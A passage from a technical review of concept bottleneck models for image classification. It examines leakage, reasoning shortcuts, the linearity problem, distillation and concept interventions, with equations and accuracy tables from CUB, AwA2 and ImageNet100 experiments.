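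By this measure, the CEM did clearly better than chance, but it may not be typical, because it got only 81.3% of concepts right on ordinary CUB photographs, whereas Saralajew and colleagues' CEM got 94.9%. The two CBMs with class-level labels did no better than chance, despite getting about 97% of concepts right on ordinary photographs. In nearly half of the images, they still predicted the old attribute, although it was no longer there. For the Blue Jay with a yellow crown, the CBM produced exactly the standard list for a Blue Jay, including the blue crown.

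Per-image labels raised the average by 7 points for the independent CBM and 3 points for the joint one. Both gains are modest, as was the improvement in the tests of where the patch-based model looked.

Generated images differ from photographs in ways that could confuse a network trained only on photographs. Bader and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only species that a separate bird classifier always recognised in ordinary generated images. A further control would be to measure the CBMs' concept accuracy on generated birds with all their normal attributes. If it stayed near 97%, the failures would have to come from the substitution, not the image style.

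### Why correct predictions do not guarantee correct concepts

A model can also predict every class correctly from concepts that don't have their intended meanings. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies these solutions, called reasoning shortcuts. In the paper's main example, a model is given two handwritten digits and must predict whether their sum is odd. Its concepts are supposed to be the digits' values, but it can classify every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and still get every answer right.

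There are many such solutions. Suppose the model reads both digits by the same rule. Its answers are always correct if the rule reads even digits as even and odd digits as odd, or if it reads even digits as odd and odd digits as even. In either case, each of the ten digits has five possible readings, which gives $2 \times 5^{10}$ rules in total, or about 19.5 million. Only one of them reads every digit correctly, but they all have the same class accuracy.

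A model can learn a wrong class predictor along with wrong concepts, which Bortolotti and colleagues call a joint reasoning shortcut. Suppose a model must predict whether the sum of two digits is even or odd, and the training pairs never have an even digit followed by an odd one. The model could reduce even digits to 0 and odd digits to 1, then subtract the second from the first. This gives 0 for every even sum and 1 for every odd sum in training, but it gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one, so the model fails on those pairs.

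Their analysis mainly concerns models trained without concept labels. A correct label for each digit would rule out both shortcuts, because the model would be penalised for classifying a 7 as a 1. CUB's class-level concept labels constrain a model much more than parity does, but they leave a similar freedom in which features it uses, because a model that can identify the species from any feature can predict all of that species' concept labels.

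### What this means for the measured accuracy gap

The published gap compares a black box with a CBM that may itself depend on features that its concept names do not describe. To estimate the cost of using concepts honestly, one would need the accuracy of a third model, whose scores are all well grounded and free of leakage. Let $A_B$, $A_C$ and $A_G$ be the label accuracies of the black box, the ordinary CBM and this grounded model. Then

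$$A_B - A_G = (A_B - A_C) + (A_C - A_G)$$

The first bracket is the gap that researchers usually report. The second is the accuracy that the ordinary CBM gains from leakage and poor grounding. If the second is positive, the reported gap understates how much accuracy is lost by predicting only from grounded concepts. A small gap, such as the 0.2 points that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found on CUB, might then mean that the concept layer had become a species classifier whose outputs are labelled as concepts.

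The size of the second bracket is unknown. The drop from 72% to 43% in the patch experiment suggests it could be large, but the 33-pixel model is a poor substitute for a grounded model. It lost legitimate evidence along with the shortcuts, which makes the drop too large, and it still used the head to predict the wings, which may make the drop too small.

Huang and colleagues provide evidence that a CBM can ground its concepts better without losing much accuracy. They built a CBM that predicts concepts from 2,000 learned patterns, each matched to one position in the network's map of image features. Additional training losses keep that map aligned with the image and encourage concepts about the same body part to use the same region. The table compares this CBM with a black box and a standard CBM on the cropped CUB photographs. "Located" is the share of concepts whose box contained the right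 body part.

| Backbone | Black box accuracy | Standard CBM accuracy | Standard CBM located | Huang and colleagues' CBM accuracy | Huang and colleagues' CBM located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 78.8% | 77.2% | 22.6% | 78.6% | 62.8% |
| ResNet34 | 82.3% | 79.1% | 21.1% | 81.1% | 70.5% |
| ResNet152 | 81.5% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 82.1% | 67.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 80.5% | 78.8% | 24.6% | 81.0% | 70.2% |
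| DenseNet161 | 82.2% | 80.4% | 26.2% | 82.6% | 65.4% |
| DeiT-Ti | 81.2% | 78.3% | 13.7% | 81.4% | 47.2% |
| DeiT-S | 82.2% | 79.6% | 12.4% | 81.5% | 46.3% |
| Swin-S | 83.4% | 81.5% | 11.7% | 83.7% | 42.4% |

Their CBM was at most 1.2 points behind the black box and beat it with five of the eight backbones. It also located far more concepts correctly than the standard CBM. Hiding the relevant body part considerably reduced its concept accuracy, as it should in a grounded model.

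This does not yet make it the third model, because a feature at one position in a deep network can still draw on most of the image. A correctly placed peak may therefore contain information from elsewhere on the bird. Huang and colleagues also trained with the class loss and graded concept scores, both of which favour leakage. Their result shows that a CBM can improve its localisation without losing accuracy, but some of that accuracy might still come from information the concepts do not describe.

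The table also suggests that scenery is not the main cause of the gap. If it were, cropping out much of the background should have reduced the gap. But the standard CBM still trailed the black box by 1.6 to 3.2 points, about the same as the 2.4 points that Koh and colleagues found for joint training on less tightly cropped photographs. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different backbones and a rectangular crop leaves some background around the bird.

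Testing a black box built on BagNet with 33-pixel patches would help to interpret the patch experiment. If it also reached only about 43%, the small patches would explain the drop, and requiring the model to use concepts would have barely reduced accuracy. If it stayed near 70%, the patches would contain plenty of information about the species that was missing from the concept scores.

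## Methods that close the gap, and where their extra accuracy comes from

Several newer concept models come within one or two percentage points of a black box's accuracy, or beat it. A person can still inspect and correct the concepts behind the class prediction if the extra accuracy comes from predicting those concepts better. But the model is partly a black box if the gain comes from information that bypasses the concepts.

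### Concept vectors and side channels

A CEM widens the channel between the image and the class. For each concept it computes two vectors from the image, $v_i^+$ for "present" and $v_i^-$ for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability $p_i$:

$$v_i = p_i\, v_i^+(x) + (1-p_i)\, v_i^-(x)$$

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) represents each concept with a vector of 16 numbers. With CUB's 112 concepts, the class predictor then receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112. The backbone in those experiments, ResNet-18, summarises each image in only 512 numbers, so the concept layer is wider than the layer that feeds it and need not lose any information.

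Both vectors depend on the image, so two birds that certainly have yellow breasts can still have different "yellow breast" vectors. An intervention sets $p_i$ to 0 or 1, but the remaining vector still carries whatever else the network stored in it. This fits the results of Saralajew and colleagues, whose probes recovered more species information from a CEM's vectors than from its scores.

A side channel is a more explicit version of the same idea. A residual post-hoc CBM adds a predictor that works directly from the backbone's features to make up for what the concepts miss. A hybrid CBM adds units without concept labels to the concept layer, and the class predictor uses these units along with the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga put 500 such units alongside 22 CUB attributes, and used the same network without the concept loss as the black-box control.

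The hybrid model classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independent CBM. Yet the two predicted the 22 attributes about equally well, with an average AUC of 93.7% for the hybrid and 93.9% for the CBM. Better concept predictions cannot explain the 26-point difference, so nearly all of it must come from information that the 22 attributes do not describe.

Coop-CBM matched a black box on CUB without a wide channel. Its class predictor receives only the concept scores, so no information can bypass them, though extra information may still leak through the scores.

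### The energy-based model, one path at a time

The energy-based model of Xu and colleagues is a useful test case because its two routes to the class can be separated. An energy is a number that is low when its inputs fit together, and the model adds up three of them:

$$E(x,c,y) = E_{\text{class}}(x,y) + \lambda_c\, E_{\text{concept}}(x,c) + \lambda_g\, E_{\text{global}}(c,y)$$

To classify an image $x$, the model searches for the concept list $c$ and class $y$ that give the lowest total of three terms. The first term is the direct path, which compares the image with the class. The other two form the concept path, which goes from image to concepts and from concepts to class. Xu and colleagues also trained each path alone.

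| Version | CUB | AwA2 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept path only | 72.6% | 90.5% | 17.5% |
| Direct path only | 82.5% | 90.9% | 26.5% |
| Both paths | 81.2% | 91.2% | 34.3% |
| Black box | 82.6% | 92.9% | 29.1% |

On CUB, the concept path alone trails the black box by 10 percentage points. Adding the direct path raises accuracy by 8.6 points, so the full model trails by only 1.4. The gap shrinks this much because the direct path is very close to a black box, and adding the concept path to it lowers accuracy by 1.3 points.

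On AwA2, the three versions are within 0.7 points of each other. The concept path is already accurate on its own there, so the direct path can add little. With only one figure per version, that gap is too small to rank them with any confidence.

Xu and colleagues also varied the weights of the three terms around the values they use for prediction. Cutting the direct path's weight to a hundredth lowered species accuracy on CUB from 81.2% to 75.6%. Concept accuracy barely changed, from 97.3% to 97.1%, so the lost species accuracy had not depended on the model's concept predictions.

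On CelebA, the full model beats both of its parts by a wide margin, but most of the gain seems to come from training the shared backbone on concept labels, as in a multitask network, rather than from using the concepts at prediction time. When Xu and colleagues cut the weight of the term that links concepts to classes to a hundredth of its usual value, accuracy was still 32.6%, 6.1 points above the direct path trained alone.

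Almost every altered setting on CUB gives an overall concept accuracy of about 68%, regardless of which weight was changed or in which direction, while the default gives 71.3%. The default result may come from a separate training run, in which case a percentage point or so of each difference in these comparisons could be noise.

The direct path limits how much correcting a concept can change the predicted class. Xu and colleagues found that their model gained less class accuracy from corrections than a plain CBM or a CEM did, which they attribute to the strict bottlenecks of those two models.

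### Large concept lists and the linearity problem

Other designs keep the bottleneck but use hundreds or thousands of concepts. A language model such as GPT-3 generates the list of concepts from the class names. A vision-language model, which is trained to match images with text, then scores how well each image fits each concept, so nobody has to label the concepts by hand.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that many of these models can ignore what the phrases mean. Let $z$ be the backbone's features for an image. If one matrix $W_c$ turns the features into concept scores and another, $W_f$, turns the scores into class scores, then

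$$W_f(W_c z) = (W_f W_c)\,z = W z$$

The two steps amount to a single linear probe on the backbone. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem and find it in the post-hoc CBM, VLG-CBM and Label-free CBM.

Suppose a class depends only on the first of two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and two concepts have the scores $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$. The class predictor can recover $z_1$ as half the sum of the scores, regardless of the concepts' names. More generally, if $W_c$ has as many independent rows as there are features, every linear classifier $W$ can be written as $W_f W_c$ for some $W_f$. Fewer rows can be enough, because a linear classifier for 100 classes uses at most 100 directions in feature space.

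To test this, Tapli and colleagues replaced a sensible concept list with 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "yeoxs", and with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, linear CBMs still scored above 85%. With relevant concepts the linear model reached 88.0%, and a linear probe on the same ResNet-50 features reached 91.3%. Models that explained their predictions with irrelevant concepts were therefore less than 3 percentage points less accurate than the one that used relevant concepts.

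The algebra also applies to Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, which pass raw scores to a linear class predictor. But those models have only 112 scores, and their backbone learned to predict the concepts, so its features depend on the concept list. Models with a frozen backbone and thousands of phrases have neither limit.

Tapli and colleagues' remedy is to compute the concept scores with a small network that has a non-linear step in the middle. It uses the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

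$$\hat{c} = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z)$$

With this change, the choice of concepts began to affect accuracy. Random strings lowered it by roughly 25 points on ImageNet100, and results varied much more between runs.

The ReLU comes before the concept scores, so the last two matrices still merge into $W_f W_2$, and the class prediction is a linear probe on the hidden layer. Tapli and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that the non-linear step prevents the model from bypassing the concepts through matrix multiplication. But the hidden layer is now trained to reproduce the concept scores, and it probably keeps less information about the class when those scores belong to random strings. It evidently still keeps a good deal, since accuracy is about 60% after a 25-point drop, and guessing would give 1%. Adding a non-linear step after the scores would prevent the matrices from merging.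 Koh and colleagues did this by passing probabilities instead of raw scores, which lowered accuracy somewhat.

Random strings work because a vision-language model maps every string into the same space as its images. The score for "yeoxs" measures how far an image lies in an arbitrary direction. A person can't interpret one such score, but many of them together can describe the image almost completely.

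The choice of vision-language model gives a further hint about where the accuracy comes from. Tapli and colleagues measure how relevant a concept list is by the entropy of each image's 100 highest scores. Low entropy means a few concepts stand out, and the maximum is $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$. The table combines two of their ImageNet100 results for their non-linear model with a ResNet backbone.

| Source of the concept scores | Accuracy | Entropy, relevant concepts | Entropy, Roman law | Entropy, random strings |
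|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 90.1% | 4.49 | 4.53 | 4.52 |
| CLIP | 89.2% | 4.48 | 4.48 | 4.56 |
| FLAIR | 87.0% | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.57 |
| SAIL | 85.6% | 3.66 | 4.50 | 4.57 |

Of the four models, only SAIL clearly separates relevant concepts from legal terms, and it gives the lowest accuracy. SigLIP and CLIP give the highest accuracy, but their scores barely distinguish the lists. On CUB, CLIP's entropy was slightly lower for Roman law (4.42) than for the human bird attributes (4.46). Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and entropy is a crude measure of relevance. But the results fit the explanation that accuracy depends on how much information about the image the scores preserve, not on what the phrases mean.

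Tapli and colleagues also report 86.7% accuracy on CUB, higher than the published results they quote for two earlier models. They give no black-box accuracy for CUB, and they ran the random-string test only on ImageNet100 and the scene dataset Places365. The CUB result therefore can't be used to measure how much of the gap the model closed or how much the concept names contributed.

### Learning from a black-box teacher

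Making the concept scores non-linear reduced accuracy with relevant concepts too. To recover some of it, Tapli and colleagues used distillation, with the linear probe on the backbone as the teacher. A student model learns to match the teacher's class scores as well as the true labels. These scores can show, for example, that a photograph of one kind of sparrow looks a little like another kind.

| Model on ImageNet100 | Accuracy | Gap to the teacher, in points |
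|---|---|---|
| Linear CBM | 88.0% | 3.3 |
| Linear CBM with distillation | 90.4% | 0.9 |
| Non-linear CBM | 82.3% | 9.0 |
| Non-linear CBM with distillation | 85.6% | 5.7 |

Distillation closed about a third of the non-linear model's gap. On Places365 it closed much less, raising accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, while the teacher reached 47.3%. The linear model with distillation has the smallest gap in the table, but it is also the model whose concept names matter least.

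In this design, a teacher could pass on its shortcuts only in a limited way. Tapli and colleagues fix the concept scores first and use the teacher to train only the weights between scores and classes. By the data-processing inequality, no choice of weights can add information that the scores lack. But if the scores already reflect the background, the teacher can increase the student's reliance on it. For example, a "webbed feet" score may be slightly higher on any photograph with water in it. A teacher that associates water with ducks would then train the student to give that small difference more weight.

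Tapli and colleagues leave open the question of leakage in distilled models. Researchers could test for it directly with the TravelingBirds images. They could train one teacher on birds with a fixed background per species and another on birds with random backgrounds, distil both into students with identical concept scores, and test the students on shuffled backgrounds. If the first student did worse, its teacher would have passed on the background shortcut.

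Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, give the teacher a larger role by letting it choose the concepts. They start from a large pool of unnamed patterns found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes image features so that only a few patterns are active at once. In each round they fit the concepts chosen so far to the teacher's outputs and find the images with the largest remaining error $R$. On those images they look for regions that the teacher relies on and the student does not, and they collect the patterns active there. The next concept is the candidate with the highest score

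$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^\top R \rVert}{\lVert c_j \rVert}$$

where $c_j$ holds pattern $j$'s activation on every image. The winner is the pattern that best accounts for what the student still gets wrong about the teacher.

Stammer and colleagues report accuracy close to the black box on six image datasets, not including CUB or AwA2. Their search looks for regions the teacher relies on, so if the teacher used water to recognise ducks, a water pattern would probably enter the list, where someone could notice the shortcut. Stammer and colleagues argue that a person can check a few dozen concepts but not thousands, and they warn that even a well-named concept may track a spurious correlation.

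### Keeping the black box and correcting it

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) makes an accurate black box respond to corrections, instead of making a concept model more accurate. Koh and colleagues had objected that even with a good probe, nobody would know how to change one concept inside a network without disturbing the others. To address this, Laguna and colleagues make the smallest change that brings the probe's output into line with the corrected concepts.

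Their method splits the network at an intermediate layer with activations $z$. They train a probe $q$ to predict the concepts from $z$, for which a small set of images with concept labels is enough. When a person supplies corrected concepts $c'$, the method searches for new activations

$$z' = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\; \lambda\, L_C\big(q(\tilde z), c'\big) + d(z, \tilde z)$$

where $L_C$ is the probe's error on the corrected concepts and $d$ is the distance from the original activations. The rest of the network then makes a new prediction from $z'$. In their simplified illustration, the network mistakes a grizzly bear for an otter, and corrections to concepts such as "fierce" and "timid" change the answer to the bear.

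To make corrections more effective, they fine-tune the network on a mixture of two class losses, one for ordinary activations and one for corrected ones. In the simplest version, they train only the layers after $z$, so the probe stays valid.

Laguna and colleagues tested the method on several datasets, including AwA2 and CUB. They report that corrections can improve the predictions of ordinary pretrained networks, and that fine-tuning makes the corrections much more effective. On chest x-rays, corrections helped the fine-tuned black boxes more than they helped CBMs.

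Before any correction, a network that has not been fine-tuned has no accuracy gap, because it is the black box. Its predictions do not have to go through the named concepts, which the probe only reads from the activations. With a linear probe and Euclidean distance, the best edit to the activations is always a weighted sum of the probe's concept directions. AwA2 has 85 concepts, so an edit can change the activations along at most 85 directions. A correction leaves a shortcut stored in any other direction unchanged, so it can add evidence about the animal without removing the influence of the grass behind it.

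In a related approach, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network on CUB with no concept loss, but repeatedly set 22 of its units to the true values of 22 attributes and penalised it for misclassifying the bird afterwards. Correcting those units then improved its predictions. The units also came to represent the attributes to some extent, with an average AUC of 80.8%.

### Deleting a shortcut concept and retraining

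If a named concept turns out to be a shortcut, the obvious repair is to delete it and retrain the model, as in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026). On AwA2, for example, someone who wanted to recognise zebras in zoos might delete the concept "plains".

Deleting the name removes the shortcut only if no other channel carries the same information. De Santis and colleagues removed 76 of AwA2's 85 attributes, and their CEM lost only 0.2 points of accuracy. If removing that many attributes barely changes a model's accuracy, removing one is unlikely to stop the model from using the grass.

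Long concept lists have the same weakness for a different reason. Tapli and colleagues' list for ImageNet100 has 4,751 concepts, while a ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 features. If the concept scores are linear in the features, at least 2,703 of the scores can be computed exactly from the others. After a concept is deleted, a retrained class predictor can then usually recover the deleted concept's score from the remaining ones and produce the same classifier as before.

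Deleting a concept is more likely to work in a plain CBM with a short concept list and well-grounded scores. Even then, a jointly trained CBM can learn to encode the missing concept in the remaining scores, as *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* showed in an example with three yes-or-no concepts. It is safer to also change the features, as Ghosh and colleagues did when they removed the background's influence from a network trained on Waterbirds.

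### Whether leakage can be harmless

Most research on concept models treats leakage as a defect. Leakage can make corrections unpredictable, since changing a score may also change whatever else the score encodes. Parisini and colleagues' results on CUB support this concern. Leakage also hides part of the model's reasoning from the user and can carry shortcuts.

Espinosa Zarlenga disputes that leakage always does this harm. He argues that people rarely know, or can afford to label, every concept that a task requires. A strict bottleneck then limits accuracy, as the 47.6% result with 22 bird attributes illustrates, unless the class predictor receives information that the concepts don't contain. He also assumes that users will not give up much accuracy for interpretability, which he considers a mild assumption and supports with user studies.

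He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let $R$ be the part of the concept layer that corrections leave alone, such as a hybrid model's free units. Sufficiency requires $R$ to hold everything the image reveals about the class beyond the concepts:

$$I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C)$$

Localisation requires that what each concept contributes to the class prediction sits in the part that a correction replaces.

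To encourage sufficiency, he adds a loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, which is the class loss after every concept has been set to its true value. If the class predictor is flexible enough, the lowest value this loss can reach is

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y;R \mid C)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the class. The first term on the right does not depend on the model, so reducing the loss means putting more class information into $R$. Localisation is much harder to optimise. Espinosa Zarlenga conjectures that it follows anyway, because reading a concept from the unit that holds its true value is simpler than encoding it again somewhere else.

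His experiments support part of this. With 22 attributes, several leaky models hardly improved when he corrected their concepts, including the hybrid with 500 free units and a CEM trained without simulated corrections. After he added $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, corrections improved all of them, so a leaky model can still benefit from corrections. The hybrid model's 73.3% comes from the version with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$.

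The effect of correcting concepts depends on where the leaked information is. With nine AwA2 attributes, joint CBMs trained with the new loss started out more accurate than an independent CBM, but lost accuracy as more concepts were corrected. These models have no free units, so the extra information was in the concept scores, and each correction overwrote some of it.

He also compared which five inputs each model's class predictor weights most heavily for each species. On average, the hybrid model shared 4.3 of the five with the independent CBM. Two independent CBMs trained with different random seeds shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the new loss shared only 2.0 with the independent CBM. He concludes that the hybrid model uses concepts much as a non-leaky model does.

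Inputs with small weights can together contribute as much to a score as the inputs with the largest weights. Suppose five concepts have a weight of 1 each, 500 free units have a weight of 0.1 each, and all of these inputs vary independently with variance 1. The concepts then contribute $5 \times 1^2 = 5$ to the variance of the species score, and the free units contribute $500 \times 0.1^2 = 5$. Half the variance therefore comes from the free units, even though the five largest weights all belong to concepts.

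Espinosa Zarlenga adds that no concept model with an incomplete concept list can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. But a CBM without leakage computes its prediction entirely from the listed concepts, so a user can trace a mistake to the concepts that caused it, even if the list can't fully explain the correct answer. In the hybrid model, the mistake may have come from any of 500 free units.

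The argument also applies less to the standard CUB benchmark, because its set of labels is complete and $R$ can add nothing once the concepts are correct. Leakage can still raise accuracy there by compensating for concept errors, but it isn't needed to make up for missing concepts.

Shortcuts are a more serious difficulty. $I(Y;X \mid C)$ counts everything in the photograph that helps predict the class beyond the listed concepts, which can include the pond behind the duck. A loss that rewards the free units for holding this information can therefore reward them for learning the pond. Espinosa Zarlenga regards the concern about shortcuts as legitimate, but treats it as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to answer it. Shortcuts matter a great deal for the accuracy gap, because a leaky model could match a black box by using the same background.

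### Corrections that make predictions worse

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), examined whether localisation and sufficiency make leakage safe. They prove that correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely.

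Correcting a concept to its true value can make a model less accurate. Suppose that two species differ only in breast colour, yellow or grey, and that the concept predictor gets the colour wrong only in the 10% of photographs taken in shade. A free unit records whether a photograph was taken in shade. The class predictor has learned to use the colour score unchanged in sunlight and reverse it in shade, so it classifies every bird correctly. If a birdwatcher then corrects the colour in the shaded photographs, the free unit still indicates shade, so the class predictor reverses the corrected values. It now misclassifies every bird in those photographs, and accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

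Both conditions hold exactly in this example. True breast colour determines the species, so the free unit can add nothing. Given the free unit, the colour score supplies the full bit needed to tell the species apart. The fault is in the class predictor, which learned to compensate for a particular error. Espinosa Zarlenga had acknowledged that benign leakage alone does not guarantee useful corrections, because they also depend on the class predictor. His extra loss would discourage this fault by training the predictor on corrected colours.

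But that loss covers only the case in which someone has corrected every concept. Real users will correct a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S\cup\{i\}} - \ell_S)\big]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the class loss after correcting the concepts in the set $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. Both $S$ and $i$ are sampled at random during training.

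They tested both losses on CUB with hybrid models, using per-image labels and 80 different sets of 50 concepts. For each model, they tried 512 random orders of correction. Without either extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average class loss by 0.0198. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, it lowered the loss slightly, by 0.0019. Yet in 91.2% of the correction orders, the loss still rose above its starting value at some point. Adding $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}}$ reduced that share to 51.4% and the average size of the worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

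The share of harmful orders makes the problem look larger than the size of the increases does, because an order counts as harmful if it raises the loss at all. But these figures are averages over photographs, and the results for an individual bird can be much worse. Verghese and colleagues point out that the random orders may also differ from those a birdwatcher would choose.

Harm was greater when the concept set left more of the species information unexplained. This complicates the case for benign leakage, since Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage necessary when concept sets are incomplete. Label accuracy stayed between 77.9% and 78.2% under all three kinds of training, although the models responded very differently to corrections.

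### Corrections on unfamiliar photographs

Leakage may matter more when photographs differ from the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga's defence cites *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, his earlier work with colleagues, as finding that leakage can severely weaken interventions in such cases.

The structure of a CEM suggests why. Suppose its "yellow breast" vector also encodes a forest path, and the bird now appears in a coffee shop. Correcting the concept selects the "present" vector, but the network computed that vector from the coffee-shop photograph. Even after a person corrects every concept, the class predictor receives input unlike any it received in training.

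In an independent CBM with yes-or-no concepts, correcting every concept replaces the class predictor's whole input, so the background can no longer affect the prediction. If the class-level concept labels identify the species, the prediction should then be right in any surroundings. Ordinary test accuracy does not measure this advantage of a strict bottleneck, which depends on someone being able to supply the concepts, including those for parts of the bird that the photograph does not show.
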